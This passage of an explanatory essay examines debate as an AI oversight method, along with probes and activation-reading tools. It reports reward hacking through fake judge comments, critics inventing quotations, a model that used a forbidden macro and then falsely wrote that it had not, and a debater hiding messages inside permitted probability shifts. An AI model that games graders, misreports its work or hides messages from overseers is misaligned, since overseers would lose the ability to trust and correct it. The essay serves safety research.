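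Replies after the critic's first statement didn't help either. Judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only the solution and that first statement. So the benefit came from a second opinion, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether a long debate can guide a judge through an argument tree to the one claim that matters.

### People who start with the wrong belief

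All the judges in those studies were models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people without expertise in the subjects debated. These were ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges mainly lacked information, and perhaps familiarity with some concepts, but the debaters had no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations.

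The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Judges chose the correct answer 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a specific claim, and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. Consultancy produced no improvement. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79, though the fall could be due to chance. These two models already knew most of the answers, so debate could not improve their accuracy much.

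The result for people is encouraging because a false belief is harder to correct than ignorance. Still, random guessing would have been right half the time. In the reading tests, where verified quotations were available, people were right 88 per cent of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the quotations alone, but we would expect such a gap if judges need evidence they can rely on.

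Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges had learned something more general than the verdict on one claim. For example, after reading a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but an improvement that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a debate gives people an understanding they can apply to other questions.

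### Training the debaters

None of the models in these debates had been trained to debate under the experiment's rules. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model on difficult mathematics problems, with a smaller model as judge. Ordinarily, the judge would read the model's solution and reward it if the answer seemed correct. In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised the solution first and received whatever share of the reward the judge withheld. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

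Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. It inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge. It did this in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

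With a critic, these tricks didn't take over and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded for actually correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

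Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training, short of what correct rewards could achieve, and the researchers don't know why. The model was evidently able to learn more mathematics than it did through debate.

In another experiment, researchers kept a set of solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to judge accurately whether a solution was correct, but when it was trained to convince the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. So a model could become good at recognising the truth without becoming good at getting the judge to accept it, even in mathematics, where a checkable argument exists. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its feedback was too erratic. The judge also had to rule on the final answer, which can be right even if a step is faulty, so pointing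 out a mistake was not enough. To be certain, the judge would have had to work out the answer itself.

Critics also learned bad habits. When their length was unlimited, they wrote so much that the judge sided with them on almost every problem, so the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. The limits kept the game balanced but left little space to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that its opponent had misread the question. Letting the first debater reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Wells and colleagues, working concurrently with smaller models and easier problems, also found that accuracy rose but that critics increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

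The study shows that debate can protect training from a judge's weaknesses for a long time if the developers keep the game balanced. The gap between the judge and the debaters was again one of length, and it was smaller than one would expect from the difference between the models. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, slightly more than the debaters could at the start.

### Advice at the chessboard

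Chess is well suited to testing intuition because strong players often sense that a move is good before they can prove it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed giving a player advice from two chess programs, one designed to help the player win and the other to make the player lose, and letting them debate. The best move can look bizarre to a person, so the helpful program might have to recommend a weaker one that looks strong. The other program can also repeat anything the helpful one says to prove that it is helping.

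Volunteers later tried a version of this online, with people as the advisers. In each of two games, a weak player faced a computer opponent and took advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The advisers, who had no chess engines, could criticise one another's suggestions, and the weak player could question them.

In the first game, the advisers' ratings were roughly 700 points above the player's, a gap at which the stronger side is expected to win about 98 per cent of the time. The player won, but at the end put a 70 per cent probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. The liars had mostly recommended good moves to build trust, and one even talked the player out of a mistake the honest adviser had suggested. Late in the game, the honest adviser proposed a pawn advance that would have led to a simple win, but everyone found the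 sacrifice it involved suspicious, and the player chose another move.

The second player was a beginner and lost. On the decisive move, a dishonest adviser recommended capturing a rook. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but time was running out, so the player took the rook and the computer took the player's queen. During the game, the player had not realised that two advisers were lying. Afterwards, the player was sure that the one who recommended the capture had lied, and also identified the other liar. The first player, by contrast, had won while trusting the wrong person, so winning the game is a poor measure of whether a judge can tell who is honest.

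These games come closer to the intuition gap than any other experiment described here. The organiser noticed that the advisers could hardly discuss more than one or two moves ahead with the beginner. They had to appeal to general strategy, where the honest adviser found it harder to justify a suggestion against the other two. But the blunder that lost the game didn't depend on intuition, since the honest adviser only needed to show that the queen could be taken on the next move. The games can't establish much, because there were only two, both played against the clock, and one was played by someone still confused about chess notation.

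Chess also gives the player feedback that a judge may not have in other settings. If advice turns out badly a few moves later, the player has reason to distrust the adviser who gave it.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested debaters who reliably know an answer but have no argument for it that a person could follow. In the reading tests, the argument was in the story, and in mathematics and programming it was a series of steps. The 2020 physics debates came closer to this case, but physicists can usually explain their intuitions if they have enough time and a willing student.

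The hospital model could provide such a test. Experimenters would first confirm that the model has learned something by checking its predictions on patients whose outcomes it hasn't been given. To find cases it can't explain, they would have an honest copy try to justify each correct prediction to doctors, at any length and without an opponent, and have another copy do the same for the wrong prediction. If the doctors couldn't tell the good explanations from the bad ones, the experimenters would include the case in the test.

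Next, two copies of the model would debate these cases, one assigned the true outcome and the other the false one, before doctors who had not seen the explanations. Neither the doctors nor the training process would have access to the patients' outcomes, which the experimenters would use only at the end to count right, wrong and undecided verdicts. They would run the same debates on cases the model could explain, to check that the debaters were competent and the doctors were paying attention.

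If the objection is right, the doctors will do no better than chance or will leave the cases undecided. Deciding 400 cases by coin toss would usually give between 180 and 220 correct answers. A score well above 220 would mean that the debate had brought out an argument that an unopposed explanation had missed, or that the dishonest debater's manner had given it away. A score well below 180 would be the most worrying result, because training on those verdicts would reward the model for contradicting its own knowledge.

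Such a test could show that a serious search had failed to find an argument humans can understand, but not that none exists. It would also take a lot of doctors' time, because the cases would be chosen for being hard to explain. A less demanding version could use chess positions that a strong network evaluates without searching ahead. Playing out the moves would be against the rules, and a long computer search afterwards would establish which debater was right.

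## Does oversight need the knowledge that debate leaves out, and can other methods supply it?

Barnes told Filan that her group's simplified goal for an alignment technique was to know everything the model knows. People who achieved this could oversee the model, because they could ask whether it was deceiving them and learn the truth. They could also use any knowledge that might help the model pursue its own goals for their own purposes. Barnes was less sure that oversight requires knowing everything the model knows. She hoped it doesn't, but she found it scary to deal with a model that knows many things it isn't telling.

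Much of what a model knows, such as its feel for chess openings, has no bearing on whether its next action is safe. A supervisor does have to find out whether a plan will hurt someone. In the arrangement Barnes described, one copy of the model proposes a plan and another looks for consequences that people would object to, such as the model gaining a lot of power. If the critic can back up its claim, the judge rejects the plan. If it can't, and the plan otherwise looks good, the judge approves the plan.

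### When the critic has only a hunch

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply and proposes pumping mostly at night, when electricity is cheap. The pressures would stay within the limits in the engineering manuals. The critic, which has learned from the records of thousands of water networks, predicts that the plan will burst a main within months. It can't identify the main or explain why it would burst, only report that similar schedules tend to lead to failures. The judge, a water engineer, finds nothing wrong with the figures.

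Barnes's rule approves the plan. To see the drawback, imagine 1,000 plans, 950 useful and 50 harmful. The critic recognises all 50 harmful plans but can prove the harm in only 40 of them.

| Rule | What the critic does | Useful plans approved | Harmful plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unless the critic proves harm | Objects as often as it likes | 950 | 10 |
| Reject after any objection | Objects only when it expects harm | 950 | 0 |
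| Reject after any objection | Objects to everything | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the realistic one. The ideal result in the second row requires a critic that objects only to harmful plans, but a critic rewarded for defeating plans has no reason to limit itself to those, and it can claim a hunch about any plan. Approving by default is then the better rule as long as the harm from a harmful plan is less than 95 times the benefit of a useful one. That may be true for pumping schedules, but it wouldn't be for plans that could poison the city.

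The figures also assume that the mix of plans stays the same, but training would change it. If judges approve by default, the proposer never loses reward for a plan whose harm the critic can't prove. Training will favour these plans whenever they look better than safe ones, so there could be many more than ten of them.

To discourage bluffing in debates, Barnes's group deducted a few points when a debater chose which part of the argument to examine, and gave back more if the debater exposed a mistake there. But a critic with a sincere hunch would also lose points, because it has no mistake to show. The engineer could instead try the schedule in one district and reward the critic according to the result. This works only if the city can tolerate the first failure, such as a burst main.

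Another option is to let the system take only actions it can defend in debate. The system would have to show that the mains can withstand the new pattern of pressure, and if it couldn't, the city would keep its current schedule. The rule would block some of the 950 useful plans. It also depends on what counts as a defence. The night-pumping plan already had a respectable one, since the pressures were within the limits. Even a judge who demanded evidence about every known way for a pipe to fail could still miss one that nobody has described.

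### What the debate safety case assumes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed account of how debate could make a system safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages the research by producing false results. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the operators reset the data centre.

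The case makes four claims. First, training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game. Second, an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. Third, further debate training during use keeps that share small. Fourth, errors this rare cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

These claims rest on several assumptions. The debaters must not hold back successful strategies during training to avoid having them reinforced. Obfuscated arguments must not win. The model that imitates the human judges must copy them accurately, and the human verdicts used in training must not be systematically wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out. The learnability results of Lechner and colleagues give less reason for confidence, because in their worst cases even errors unrelated to the arguments can leave the debaters with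 nothing to learn from.

The evidence on human input is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable, so confidence is some guide to which verdicts to trust. They also found that judges who began with lower confidence benefited more from debate. Weaker AI judges in the same study did not improve, though nobody had trained them to imitate people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a narrower requirement of the safety case, that debate should give a weak judge a more accurate signal, and only on questions with checkable answers.

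Knowledge that nobody can argue for poses its most direct threat to the claim that good play means few wrong answers. To support that claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal procedure that explores the whole argument tree and consults a judge about every path. Debate is supposed to reach the same result with a fraction of the work. But if a truth is known only through experience of many examples, no path in the tree leads to it, and the ideal procedure misses it too.

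Buhl and colleagues list this objection and treat it as a limit on the questions debate can answer. They are right if the procedure gives no answer in such cases, as they expect when an argument is unstable in prover-estimator debate. The agent is then less useful but no more dangerous. But if there is a persuasive argument for the wrong answer and only a hunch against it, the procedure will return the wrong answer.

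Damage that no critic can put into an argument can also undermine the claim about harm. Say the agent takes 10,000 actions during a project and would need 100 bad ones to sabotage it. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it makes about 10 bad actions. If another 2 per cent of its actions do damage of this kind, the total is about 210. That would be enough to sabotage the project, because the safety case deliberately assumes that the errors work together as harmfully as possible.

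Repeating the debate wouldn't catch a flaw that the critic can't explain, because every debate would miss it for the same reason. Under the proposal, the company uses a finished paper only if it passes several debates in a row. That helps when debates miss flaws independently. If each had an independent even chance of missing a flaw, ten debates would all miss it in about one in 1,000 papers. Continued training wouldn't catch an unexplainable flaw either, because it uses the same game and the same kind of judge.

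The remaining claim, that training produces good debaters, could fail for a related reason. Buhl and colleagues note that it may be hard for a model to turn what it has learned from experience into deductive arguments, which could make training impractically slow.

The safety case could therefore hold even if some knowledge cannot be argued for in debate, provided the questions are well chosen. AI research suits it because researchers can run experiments and the questions exclude value judgments. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with 2025 techniques. They also expect the most dangerous systems to work in settings where a few errors are enough to cause a catastrophe. They hope that earlier systems, used under careful conditions, can help solve the problem for later ones.

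### A correct verdict with a chosen interpretation

A research paper can mislead without containing a false statement, and Buhl and colleagues concede that debates about its truth might not catch this. In September 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Holland, Zhu and Xue, formalized the problem mathematically. Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe makes only accurate statements, but selects evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the debate was not about the cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict and also forms an opinion about who is to blame.

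In the mathematical version, Alice gives a probability for each step of a long computation. Bob objects if her probability is too far from his own estimate, but he has to allow a small difference because both of them estimate from samples. Alice can use this allowance to send a message, moving every probability slightly up to suggest one thing or slightly down to suggest another.

Small shifts add up over many tosses of a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time if the message is "poor maintenance" and 49 per cent if it is "poor design". Someone who guesses the message from the majority of 100 tosses will be right about 58 per cent of the time. With 10,000 tosses, they will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

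Holland and colleagues prove that if each shift is small enough, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs "yes". The information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until it includes a substantial share of her message.

But the permitted shifts must be smaller than 1 in 2,400 even for the least sensitive computations the theorem covers, so Alice would need millions of steps to convey much. The theorems also don't show whether a judge would notice or be swayed by what a transcript reveals. The bridge example is more worrying than the mathematics, because a debater choosing among true facts has much more freedom than one adjusting probabilities.

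As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's recent figures lean the same way on average. With a window of 100 steps, he can detect a lean about a tenth as large as he could in a single figure. If Alice does not shift her figures, she still wins true cases at least 60 per cent of the time. If her lean is large enough for the window to catch, she wins at most once in 150. The judge has to do more checking, and the test only catches a steady lean in one direction.

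Selective evidence may also change the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two language models accuse different suspects in detective stories with known solutions. Both have the same evidence, which they may interpret but not invent. The experiments test whether a debater can move the verdict towards its side by choosing and framing facts, and the paper concludes, as its title says, that cognitive biases compromise debate. Banning false statements would therefore not be enough to secure the good human input that debate is assumed to have.

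### What it costs to be understood

An AI system that may act only on what it can defend has to produce defences that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured part of the difficulty of doing this at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model on primary-school mathematics problems, at first rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

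The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned rewards in a helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After several rounds, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could before training, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model rewarded only for correctness was still more accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 per cent for the checkable model and 80 per cent for the other. The loss of accuracy from making solutions understandable is known as the legibility tax, and here it doubled the number of wrong answers.

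The method also needed a verifier of the right size. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as a cause, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the prover's work.

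Kim and Lee avoided the tax by using one model to solve each problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right for 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee's version of the older method got only 22.3 per cent right, but they point out that it may have done badly because the prover could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

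These results are encouraging for knowledge that already has the form of steps, but much less so for a hunch. Both experiments used problems with known answers and step-by-step solutions, and Kim and Lee count a rewritten solution as faithful if it keeps the original answer, even if the reasoning is different. In the case of the burst water main, such a method might produce a neat argument unrelated to why the critic expects a burst. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning that seems coherent at each step might still skip critical steps that only strong models can fill in, which can make it hard for a weaker judge to use.

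People disagree about whether anyone would choose a less capable system because it can explain itself. Some think the leading developer may be months ahead of its rivals and could give up part of that lead and still be ahead. Others think many groups will have valuable systems, so a developer that accepts a large loss of performance will fall behind. A regulator could reduce this competitive pressure, at least within one country, by imposing the same rule on every developer.

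Competition can also arise inside a single system. If the overseer uses only what it can explain while the planner uses everything it has learned, the overseer may fail to recognise the plans it is supposed to catch. The restriction works only if it applies to the planner as well.

### Reading knowledge with a probe

Researchers can also try to read a model's knowledge from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which activations accompany, for example, honest and deceptive answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced one of the stronger results. A probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B caught 86.7 per cent of deceptive answers in a role-playing test, at a setting that also flagged 1 per cent of ordinary answers. Even this probe would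 be hard to use where deception is rare. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, it would catch about 87 and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Probes are promising for intuitions because they don't require the model to put its reasons into words. A probe might show that the critic sincerely expects the main to burst, even if the critic can't explain why. But probes still depend on human concepts, because people have to label the examples of honesty or truth, and people can check a probe only where they know the answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for truth generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, but identifies questions people cannot verify as the main challenge.

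In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods designed for such questions. Some train a model on easy questions and rely on it generalizing to hard ones, while others use no labels. The researchers built datasets in which some feature stood out more than truth, the training examples were unbalanced, or some questions had no definite answer. No method did reliably well on any of these, and combining methods helped only partly. The feature that stands out could be what a person would believe, which the human simulator in the vault example reports instead of the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that correct feedback can produce honest answers under certain conditions, but someone has to know enough to give it.

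### Readers that write in English

Other tools describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles also worked on kinds of input they had not been trained on, and they matched or beat earlier methods on auditing tests. But someone has to think of the right question, and the question can suggest an answer.

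A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic. One copy turns an activation into a short English text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewarded more accurate reconstruction. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

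The explanations revealed things the model had not said. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that explanations showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested in 26 per cent of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

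The explanations also contain made-up claims. For example, they may name a particular king when the input text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in explanations of neighbouring words. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, because nobody has an independent record of the model's internal reasoning.

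The second copy checks whether each explanation identifies the activation, which doesn't establish that the explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it falsely, just as "the dentist's house" can lead a visitor to the right door even if the dentist has moved out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with activations from 40 conversations. In 320 comparisons, the correct explanation beat the explanation of a different activation every time. Against a fluent version of itself with one to four false claims, it won 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50.

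Researchers are working on both the explanations and the model being explained. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training so that a text has to convey a range of possible activations instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of inventions but did not eliminate them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the model itself so that its activations are easier to decode, and measures how much this worsens ordinary language prediction. The legibility tax may therefore return as poorer prediction.

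Because the explanations are in English, they are least trustworthy for concepts that people don't have. The text might omit such a concept and still reach a reconstruction score of 0.7. Or it might use a familiar phrase that lets the second copy recover the activation but misleads people. These failures matter less when the question is in human terms. The vault's owner needs "the diamond is gone" to appear only when it is true, and doesn't need a word for every variable in the predictor.

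### Giving the tools to debaters

A debater with such a tool could offer the judge a new kind of evidence. The critic might say that when the proposer chose its plan, its activations referred to avoiding inspection. If the proposer disputed this reading, the two could agree on a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and put the resulting change into the model. The rhyme changed about half the time. A judge can follow the prediction that editing the explanation will change the rhyme without understanding the network, but debaters could still disagree about what a success rate of one half shows.

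The closest evidence on debaters with these tools comes from AI agents that audit other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent a model whose hidden motive was to exploit known mistakes in the systems that score AI answers. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, while agents with other tools found it in less than 3 per cent. Success also depended on which layer of the network the agents examined. Explanations from about halfway through the network mentioned the motive, but those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits.

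Questioning a model can reveal more than reading its activations. In *AuditBench* (2026), agents investigated a range of models with hidden behaviours and had ten guesses at each. The best tools overall only questioned the model. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models but made little difference on another. Each search had a single investigator, so the results don't show what would happen if an opponent tried to explain the evidence away.

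For intuitions, the most useful thing to read from a model may simply be which answer it believes. In the hospital debate, the doctor could use a reliable method of reading this to identify which copy was defending the model's real prediction. The track record can't distinguish the copies because they share it. But if that record is good, once the doctor knows the real prediction, they have a reason to accept it without any argument for it.

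The same idea would change the choice between default rules. Suppose a reader can tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the critic believes its objection, and the critic objects to all 1,000 plans for the city. The judge rejects the 40 plans the critic can prove harmful, and any others where the reader reports a sincere objection. On average, about 902 of the 950 useful plans go ahead, and one harmful plan gets through for every two batches of 1,000. This assumes that the critic's sincere hunches are correct, which people would have to establish from its record on other plans.

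It also assumes that the reader stays accurate, which is already in doubt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent, and the oracles confidently made up some answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes one remedy, asking an oracle several times and keeping only the answers that mostly agree, but this won't catch an error the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from models hiding a secret word can learn to miss the concept they are supposed to reveal.

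Debate training would make sincerity harder for the reader to detect. If a critic wins whenever the reader classifies it as sincere, training rewards activations that look sincere, just as it rewards speeches that sound convincing. Developers could keep the reader out of the reward and use it only to check the critic afterwards, on plans whose results they know. They would then know how far to trust the verdicts, but they could no longer use the reader to reject plans during training.
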